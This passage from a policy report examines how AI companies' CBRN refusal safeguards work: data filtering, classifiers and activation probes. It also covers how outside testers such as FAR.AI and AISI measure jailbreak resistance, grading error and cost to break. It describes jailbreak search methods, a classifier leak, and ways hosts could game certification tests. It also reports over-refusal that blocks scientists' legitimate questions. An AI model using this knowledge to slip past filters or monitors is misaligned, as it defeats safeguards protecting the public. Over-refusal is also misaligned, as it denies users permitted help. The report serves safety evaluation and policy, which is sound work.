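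Anthropic sorts biology content into four zones. Fable's filter blocks three of them: clearly harmful content, dual-use content, and a safety margin of questions that are very likely benign but close to dual-use. It allows the fourth, clearly benign content. The margin is there because a filter makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. Widening it stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more questions from students and doctors.

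### Where companies and Congress draw the line

Anthropic's filters block a much wider range of queries on some models than on others. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, the filters on that 2025 model are meant to stop "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" and allow general scientific discussion. Fable 5 is much more capable, and when it launched in June 2026 its filters blocked almost all biology queries. Since August they have allowed most everyday medical and educational questions, but they still block queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

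The same question about a virus can therefore get a full answer from one Claude model and not from another. This is reasonable, because a stronger model's answer is more useful to an attacker. But it means a certificate can't use one list of forbidden topics for every model. The certifier would first have to measure what each model can do.

OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers from using its services to develop, obtain or use CBRN weapons. Its 2025 system cards drew a finer distinction within biology, between help with weaponisation and high-risk dual-use help, meaning practical assistance that could enable someone to create a self-replicating agent, even for ordinary research. OpenAI aimed to block both for general users while allowing general explanations. Google's policy on generative AI, as revised in December 2024, is vaguer. It bans dangerous and illegal activities, including instructions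 for making illegal or regulated substances, and lets Google make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. A certifier could not score individual answers against policies this general and would need the detailed rules that the companies use to train their filters.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion fits the idea of uplift. Fable's filter blocks much that the bill would not count as a catastrophic risk.

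The exclusion is narrow because it covers only "information", while the danger the bill describes is "assistance". A model that studies a user's failed results and finds the mistake is giving assistance that no website offers, even if every fact in its answer is public. The bill is less clear about a model that combines facts from fifty obscure papers into one plan. A developer would argue that the exclusion applies because each fact was already public, and an IVO could reply that nobody had published the plan itself.

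The exclusion would also be hard to apply to individual answers. Graders would have to search the public record for each one, and a post on an obscure forum is technically public even if few attackers would find it. A certificate could instead use the idea to limit over-blocking, by requiring models not to refuse to explain what is in an ordinary textbook.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear queries

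Companies have published much more about their biology filters than about their chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The Sonnet 4.5 filters cover all four CBRN categories. For Fable 5.2, the current version, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the June launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists chemistry among the topics on which Fable 5 would not answer questions. Neither list includes radiological or nuclear weapons. Fable may well have filters for these too, but a certifier should not have to guess whether it does.

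OpenAI's filters had a similar emphasis on biology in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a two-stage system whose fast first stage checked only whether content was related to biology. Such a system would not send a question about nuclear physics to its second stage, so OpenAI would have to catch dangerous nuclear questions by other means.

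In August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This is one of the few published figures for nuclear queries. As with account monitoring, it means little without the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

Companies have reasons to put biology first. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to obtain, so advice alone helps an attacker less. Governments also classify much of the sensitive nuclear knowledge, and a company can't easily test whether a model gives answers that the company isn't legally allowed to hold. Both reasons are weaker for chemical weapons.

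A filter built for one kind of harm needs further work before it can cover another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which concerns filters against hacking, notes that extending them to biological weapons would take suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. The same is probably true of extending a biology filter to nuclear weapons. A certificate should therefore give separate results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear queries, and should not cover any category the certifier has not tested.

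### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers build refusal in layers and can add the first before training starts. Software scans the training text, and the developer removes documents about the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI filtered CBRN material this way for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025.

Data filtering is attractive mainly because it is hard to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on open-weight language models, using stand-ins for real knowledge of biological threats. The paper argues that methods applied after the main training typically fail to remove the circuitry behind unwanted knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), later studies found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing those methods.

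Developers of specialised biology models already filter training data. Evo 2's developers trained it on genetic sequences but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. But other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, so filtering does not make a model permanently safe.

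A host that keeps its model's parameters on its own servers needs this protection less, because strangers can't retrain the model. It would still help if a thief stole the parameters, the host let customers fine-tune the model, or someone got past the other safeguards. But a user can paste in a document the model never saw in training, and the model may be able to reason from it. Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest scientists. The 2024 proposal for vetted access dealt with this by adding a second model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions an alternative technique that can produce one model with the dual-use ability and one without.

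### Training the model to refuse or to answer in part

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to behave well. People or other models grade its answers to dangerous requests, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. If graders reward only full help or flat refusal, the model will handle dual-use questions badly, because neither response suits such questions.

In 2025 OpenAI began training models for "safe completions" instead. This training rewards the model for being useful and penalises unsafe content in its answer, regardless of how suspicious the question looks. If a user asks how a poison affects the body, the model might describe the symptoms and say when to call an ambulance, but leave out anything that would help a poisoner.

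Partial answers are good for users but harder to grade. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by having a model list the points that a detailed answer to each dangerous question would contain. A grading model then counted how many of those points the tested answer contained. An answer was classed as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. A certifier could use the same approach but would need experts to check the lists, since a fluent answer can cover every point and still be wrong.

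Training alone gives little protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model without classifiers refused only 14% of a large set of jailbreak attempts.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

The same model refused more than 95% of those attempts once the researchers added Constitutional Classifiers. These are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, both harmful and harmless, and software adds translated and rephrased versions. The developer trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the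 list and repeats the process.

Before that automated test, Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack an early version. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The attackers had to get answers to ten CBRN questions, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No attacker submitted a report with all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though they did extract some harmful information.

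One report seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A certifier that tested only the classifier would have missed the fault.

The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but Sharma and colleagues tested its resistance only with automated attacks. A certificate that listed the thousands of hours of human testing beside the small increase in refusals would therefore mislead readers, because the two results come from different versions.

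Later human tests had worse results. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested a system with the same two-classifier design, this time with eight CBRN questions. Attackers found four jailbreaks that obtained all eight answers at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours each. The researchers then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request. This made the system harder to jailbreak but 50% more expensive. To reduce the cost, they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

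### Probes on the model's internal activity

The researchers saved much more by reading the model's own internal activity. As a model writes, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A linear probe gives each number a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

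Here ψ is the activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The host has already computed the activations to produce the answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

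One alarming word can briefly raise a probe's score, so the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The two make fairly different errors, so they perform better together than either alone.

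Anthropic ran this system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 55,000 of every million requests for a second check, and the system would have refused about 500. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A "serious jailbreak" is one that obtained more than five of the eight answers at half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (two-classifier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
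|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The improvement in security is less certain than it appears from the table. Attackers found only one serious jailbreak in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. That range includes the rate for the oldest design. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. No attacker obtained all eight answers from the final system, but the same was true of the third design in the table until experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort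 and automated tools.

Google has also added probes to Gemini models in public use, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), put the cost of the company's classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. Cost is therefore becoming a weak excuse for leaving traffic unscreened.

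### When the filters block honest questions

False refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, are the main drawback of these filters for users. The published rates look small but use different units. The Sonnet 4.5 system would have refused 0.05% of requests. At Fable 5's launch, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain dozens of requests, and Fable's figure also includes blocked hacking requests. Neither figure separates honest users from attackers, so neither is strictly a rate of false refusals.

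An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher refusal rate among scientists. Suppose that 10,000 of every million requests come from professional biologists and chemists, and that they receive 400 of the 500 refusals. The overall refusal rate is 0.05%, but the scientists' rate is 4%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A certifier should therefore measure false refusals on questions from working scientists as well as on ordinary traffic.

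Users complained about Fable 5's biology safeguards soon after its launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of biology questions sent to a weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Some false refusals are unrelated to science. Anthropic warns users of Sonnet 4.5 that its filters can react to encoded data, including the character strings that programmers use to label versions of their code.

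Anthropic argues that a broad filter allowed it to release Fable 5 for other work weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. It was also open about the likely false alarms. The argument is reasonable for programmers, who got a better model sooner, but the filter blocked legitimate work by biologists. Vetted access can restore some of that work, though students and small laboratories may not qualify.

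Excessive blocking can drive customers away, just as strict monitoring can. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such blocking (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The weaker model that answers the questions Fable blocks may answer them well. A certificate could count a hand-over as a false refusal only if the weaker model's answer is clearly worse than Fable's would have been. It should also require the host to tell the user about the switch, because a doctor who thinks Fable answered may trust a poorer answer too much.

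### Prescribing a method or a result

A certificate can specify which safeguards a host must install, or it can set a required result and let the host choose the safeguards. The two samples below are illustrations with invented numbers.

> *Illustration of a method-based criterion.* The host must remove documents on producing listed agents from the model's training data and train the model to refuse operational help with CBRN weapons. It must screen every request with one classifier and every answer with another, stop an answer as soon as a classifier flags it, and retrain both classifiers at least every six months.

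Under one possible result-based criterion, testers send the hosted model 500 confidential requests, some of them disguised, for operational help in each of the four CBRN categories. The model may give meaningful help with at most 1% of the requests in any category. Scientists and teachers then send 2,000 legitimate questions that the certifier has classed as general science. Refusals and clearly worse answers may together make up at most 1% of the host's responses to these questions.

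An auditor can check the method-based version quickly, and a small host knows exactly what to buy. But it goes out of date quickly. If a certificate had required separate classifiers for requests and answers in early 2025, it would have held companies to a design that Anthropic's researchers replaced within a year with one that uses about one twenty-eighth of the computing. A host could also install every item on the list and still fail to stop an answer because of a fault like the 128-token one.

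The result-based version lets companies adopt better safeguards as they appear, and it covers false refusals directly. However, a host may tune its filters to the kind of questions that testers send. A pass also means little if the questions are poor or the testers aren't skilled at disguising them. Some safeguards, such as data filtering, may hardly affect the score in a test of the whole system but matter a great deal if the model is stolen.

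It is sensible to judge refusal mainly by results and to prescribe only the few measures that outside tests can't assess. These include screening all traffic, since testers see only their own requests, and a duty to hold back a model that fails. Anthropic recently held back models voluntarily. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei's statement in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic set that standard itself and can lower it when a competitor gets ahead. Under a certificate, an outside body would set the standard, and a company that released a model that failed to meet it would lose its legal protection.

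## Testing refusals from outside: pass marks, error rates and cost to break

An outside body needs a test result it can defend in court before it can take away a company's legal protection. It has to turn "refuses CBRN queries" into a list of requests, a set of attacks, a rule for grading answers and a pass mark. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published a detailed example, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the method and reports how leading hosted models performed.

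### How FAR.AI's test works

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a plainly harmful aim. The other half are technical questions with no stated aim, about matters with little legitimate use however the questions are worded. Two outside specialists rated each technical question for whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could reword it to look innocent. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the procedures overlap more with ordinary industrial work.

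The researchers then built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 known jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they screened the attacks in three stages. In the first, they tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which took 60,000 attempts per model. An attack advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least half the requests. The second stage used 24 new requests per domain and the same 50% threshold. In the third, they tried the surviving attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

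FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

| Model | Requests answered with no attack (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen attacks (of 500) | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found |
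| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For the first column of results, FAR.AI sent each request ten times without any attack and counted it as answered if even one reply was useful. A certifier using only this test would have seen no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 could have been advertised as refusing 96% of requests. Only the attacks showed how much the models differed. The expert's choice of attacks also made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

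The runs without attacks also show where each company had put its filters. Fable 5's system blocked every request in every domain, including radiological and nuclear ones, before the model wrote anything. Gemini's blocked nearly all the biological requests and almost nothing else, while Grok's blocked most of the biological requests and some of the chemical ones. The random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok in every domain except biology. But other layers can also stop attacks, since GPT-5.6 Sol's system withstood the chemical attacks despite blocking hardly any chemical requests before the model started writing.

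A developer can also fix one domain and neglect the rest. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number was similar or larger on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a result with no universal jailbreaks is "not a certificate of safety", because the researchers tested only a sample of attacks and held some back. A failure is more informative than a pass, since it means attackers can succeed with methods that competitors already block. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a condition of public purchasing. A safe-harbour scheme could also use it as an inexpensive first test to rule out the weakest systems.

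### How grading errors move the pass mark

FAR.AI uses three automated graders because 60,000 answers are too many for people to read. One scores how much the answer helps with the harmful request, one scores its relevance, and one counts how many items from a list of harmful details it contains, an approach adapted from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it reaches the threshold on all three.

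Staff at FAR.AI labelled 600 answers themselves and checked the graders against those labels. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones (58 of 246).

These misses make the test more lenient than its 75% threshold suggests. If an attack worked on 75% of requests, the graders would catch about three-quarters of those successes and add a few false ones. The recorded rate would be about 58%, so FAR.AI would not count the attack as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded at 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the harmful answers, so even an attack that worked every time would be recorded at only 67%.

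This might partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology. The calculation assumes that the graders miss the same share of every attack's successes. That can't be quite right, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. The biology figure also comes from only 60 harmful answers, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 23% to 46%. A certifier should still have people reread the biology answers before it reports that no attack worked.

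Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect the ranking, because the graders missed similar shares for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%). The share for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the 200 sampled answers from those models included no harmful ones. That is mild evidence that their safeguards were strong, but the answers came from earlier versions, and 200 are too few to rule out a success rate of 1%.

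The human labels also have flaws. After the first round, staff rechecked the 84 answers on which a person and the software graders had disagreed and changed 18 of the labels, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They did not recheck the answers on which both had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain. The staff were experts in attacking models, not in weapons, and judged whether an answer was specific rather than whether it was correct. A specific but useless recipe would therefore count as a success. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the wider gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the danger to the public.

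False alarms matter more if the pass mark applies to individual answers. Under the result-based criterion imagined earlier, a model could give meaningful help with at most 1% of 500 requests in each category, or five requests. If the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers, they would record about 11 failures for a perfect model, and it would lose its certificate. At the 7.6% rate that FAR.AI measured for chemistry, they would record 38. The real numbers would probably be lower, because a flat refusal is easier to grade than the borderline answers in FAR.AI's sample.

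A certifier can remove most false alarms by having a specialist read every flagged answer. Harmful answers that the graders miss are harder to find. Suppose the graders flag nothing in 60,000 answers, and a specialist reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing harmful. Up to about 600 of the answers, or 1%, could still be harmful. The specialist would do better to read the answers that came closest to the graders' thresholds.

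### What the cost to break measures

FAR.AI's headline figure for Grok 4.5, $58, is the amount the researchers spent on the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so an appendix to the report estimates what a more sensible search would cost. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, enough to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one fairly reliably, and stops at the first attack that passes. The cost is then roughly

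price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates

The correction is needed because ten working attacks may be variations on one idea. The attacker then has fewer separate ways in than the count suggests, so the estimate goes up.

Suppose that each attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in ten survives the first check, and one in fifty passes the full test. Every attack needs eight attempts for the first check, and the tenth that survive need another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts per attack. Testing fifty attacks then takes 875 attempts and costs about $44, or $88 if near-duplicates double the cost. Giving all fifty attacks the full 103 attempts would cost about $258, or $515 with the same doubling.

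FAR.AI's real estimates show the same pattern. Finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost about $102 with the first check and $719 without it. Outside biology, the estimates with the check run from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under all the settings the researchers tried.

The order of the domains is less stable. The launch announcement calculates cost by dividing spending by jailbreaks found, which makes cyber the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24. By the appendix's method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was broken, at $206. A certificate that used a dollar threshold would have to fix the formula beforehand, or companies and certifiers could choose whichever version suited them.

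When no attack works, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI assumes three successes, about the largest expected number that is still reasonably compatible with finding none. This gives the same cost, more than $14,200, for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the two weaker models in biology. The figure depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so a longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher one. A well-funded group could easily pay $14,200.

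These estimates cover only what the model's provider would charge someone who already had FAR.AI's tools, not the attacker's time or the risk of being caught. At the rates FAR.AI found, a random search in one domain would take on average at least 127 harmful requests on Grok 4.5 and at least 444 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A host that met the access criterion should notice that many. A certifier that tests refusal and monitoring separately will therefore miss some of the protection they give together. It could measure that combined protection by recording when the host suspends the testers' accounts.

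### No successes in a thousand tries

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a certifier tries 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 attacks of one kind all fail, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. The model might be impossible to break in this way, but the result is also consistent with a 0.3% success rate, which would give another 1,000 tries a 95% chance of at least one success.

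If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts succeed, a certifier would therefore need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures. The best system in Anthropic's own tests, which combined a probe and a classifier, had one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts would miss a weakness that rare 99.5% of the time.

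The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, but FAR.AI's attacks are not, because they share components. If 1,000 related attacks provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3%.

The larger problem is that real attackers learn. FAR.AI's attacks are fixed. The researchers wrote them without seeing how the model under test would respond, so the test doesn't measure the risk from an adaptive attacker, who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt. If a fixed attack has a 0.1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 70 tries is about 7%. If an attacker starts at 0.1% but learns enough from each failure to add another 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the chance of at least one success rises to about 92%.

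FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one needs a long search against the live model, and repeating that search for hundreds of requests would be too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated attack that, according to its list of work, produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show only that these models resist common attacks, which is what FAR.AI claims.

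### Counting expert hours

In AISI's own safeguard tests, staff pose as attackers with the companies' cooperation, adapt their methods as they go, and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. In another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

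The time needed to break a single model also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, includes a comparison in which biological misuse took five hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI also found almost no relationship between models' scores on a hard science exam and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so a certifier can't assume that a more capable model is safer. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

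Expert hours are easy to understand and account for testers adapting their attacks, but one measurement gives only a rough estimate. If breaks come at random at a steady rate, a single break after seven hours is compatible with an average from about 2 to 280 hours. Several teams would have to test each model to narrow that range. The result also depends on the testers' skill. A certifier that hired mediocre testers would report longer times, which its customers would prefer. The body that accredits certifiers could guard against this by giving every team the same practice system with known weaknesses and measuring how quickly the team finds them.

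Public contests bring in many more attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. The attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time, and only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded. Skill varies a lot, so a small team of testers might easily lack anyone who could break the model. Gray Swan's contests are not limited to weapons, and a certifier would want a contest that covered only weapons.

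### Why published results disagree

Gray Swan also runs its own chemical and biological tests, which cover newer models than FAR.AI's do. Single attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeed 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Gray Swan counts each harmful answer, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests. A model can give many harmful answers without having a universal jailbreak.

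The more useful count depends on the weapon. Someone who needs help with hundreds of steps in a biological project would want a universal jailbreak. For a simple poison, a few lucky answers might be enough. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 attempts would produce at least one about 76% of the time.

An earlier test, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), reported much higher rates. The researchers sent ten commercial models 380 requests, each in three versions: direct, disguised, and as part of a stronger attack. They wrote 200 of the requests, 50 for each CBRN category, and took the rest from an existing collection that also covers explosives. Two people classified every answer as safe or unsafe. On the 200 new requests, the median success rate across the models was 33.8% for direct requests and 86.0%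 for the strongest attack. Chemical weapons were the easiest subject to get help with (71.3%) and nuclear weapons the hardest (55.1%).

A year later FAR.AI found that direct requests almost never worked. Better safeguards probably explain some of the difference, since the models in the 2025 test are now old. The tests also differ, because a quarter of the new requests in the 2025 test were for knowledge rather than instructions, and an answer in that test could count as unsafe without the specific detail that FAR.AI looks for.

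The headline range in Kumar and colleagues, from 2% to 96%, compares Claude Opus 4's best result with Mistral Small's worst. Across the three versions of the requests, Claude's rate ran from 2% to 28% and Mistral's from 89% to 96%. The gap is still very large, but a certifier should compare models under the same attack. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results.

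In July 2026 the networking company Cisco reported attack success rates of up to 88% for biological weapons queries within five turns of conversation. None of the chatbots it tested was fully resistant, as Constantin reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). In the same month, FAR.AI used random search to test four models and found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of them. Both results could be correct, because an attack can succeed on some requests without being universal. But a company could truthfully quote whichever result it preferred, so the certificate has to state what counted as a success.

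### Setting the pass mark

When the US government issued its order of June 2026, neither it nor Anthropic could point to a rule for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model came off the market. According to F5 (2026), the order followed a jailbreak demonstrated by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal.

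The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy, as Ferreira explains in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). A certificate could suspend the company's protection at once for a jailbreak that scored high on all three, and might allow a week to fix a narrow one. Since AI companies fund the forum, the government or the certifiers should choose the cut-offs.

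A pass mark should also allow for chance. Under the imagined criterion, a model with five failures in 500 requests would barely pass the 1% mark, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a certifier needs 299 requests with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

Small tests are also unfair to good developers. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the rule allows, would fail the 473-request version about two-thirds of the time by chance. With 2,000 requests and at most 12 failures allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time, and the public would have the same protection. But the certifier would need 8,000 good questions to cover all four CBRN categories.

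Certifiers can apply the same arithmetic to expert testing. If several teams spend a total of 300 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, the certifier can be 95% confident that testers of that skill would need at least 100 hours on average to find one. A certificate might require this as well as a clean result on a fixed set of attacks. The fixed set allows fair comparisons between companies, and expert testing shows how the model responds when attackers adapt their methods.

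The pass mark must also cover harmless questions, as the imagined criterion does. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but it lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on the other. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score 87%. So would a model that helped with 15% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones. The second model should not get a certificate, so the two measures need separate pass marks.

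The biosecurity organisation SecureBio already reports these error rates separately. Its BioTIER test has 542 expert-written questions in three tiers: topics that developers should restrict, risky topics that should be open to verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. A certifier could send the middle tier twice, once from an ordinary account, which should get refusals, and once from a vetted account, which should get answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same questions on different days, so the certifier would also have to repeat the test. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%.

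Whole-system tests can also hide a weak layer. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, the complete system refused every request in one set, but an early version of the model rarely refused them with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have faced almost no other protection. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the set without the classifiers, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Customers can't switch off the classifiers, so nobody testing the public product would have found this weakness. The work took 18 days from first access to the final report, so a certifier could probably do it without delaying a release for long.

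### Tests that companies can learn

Publishing a test lets outsiders check the certifier's work, but it also lets developers train their models on it. A model might learn to refuse 360 known requests in 1,500 known disguises and still answer a new request or a known one in a new disguise. FAR.AI accepts some training on its test, because its standard is meant to get companies to fix common weaknesses. It showed the companies an unredacted report before publication and withheld details from the public that might help attackers. Fixing those exact faults makes a company's model safer, but the model's next score on the same test will overstate the improvement.

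Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. This protects them well from other people's web searches but less well from the company under test, which receives every question and has most of them in its logs after one round. The company's monitoring system may flag and keep the most dangerous ones. The certificate could forbid the company to train on these questions, and the certifier could check by mixing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If the model refused 99% of the old questions and 90% of the new ones, the certifier would have good reason to suspect that the company had trained on the old ones.

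A host could also recognise the certifier's accounts and apply stricter filters to them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. To detect similar behaviour by a host, the certifier should send some of its questions from accounts that look like ordinary customers' and compare the results. The host's monitoring should suspend those accounts, so the testers would need many of them, and the certificate's terms would have to permit false identities for this purpose.

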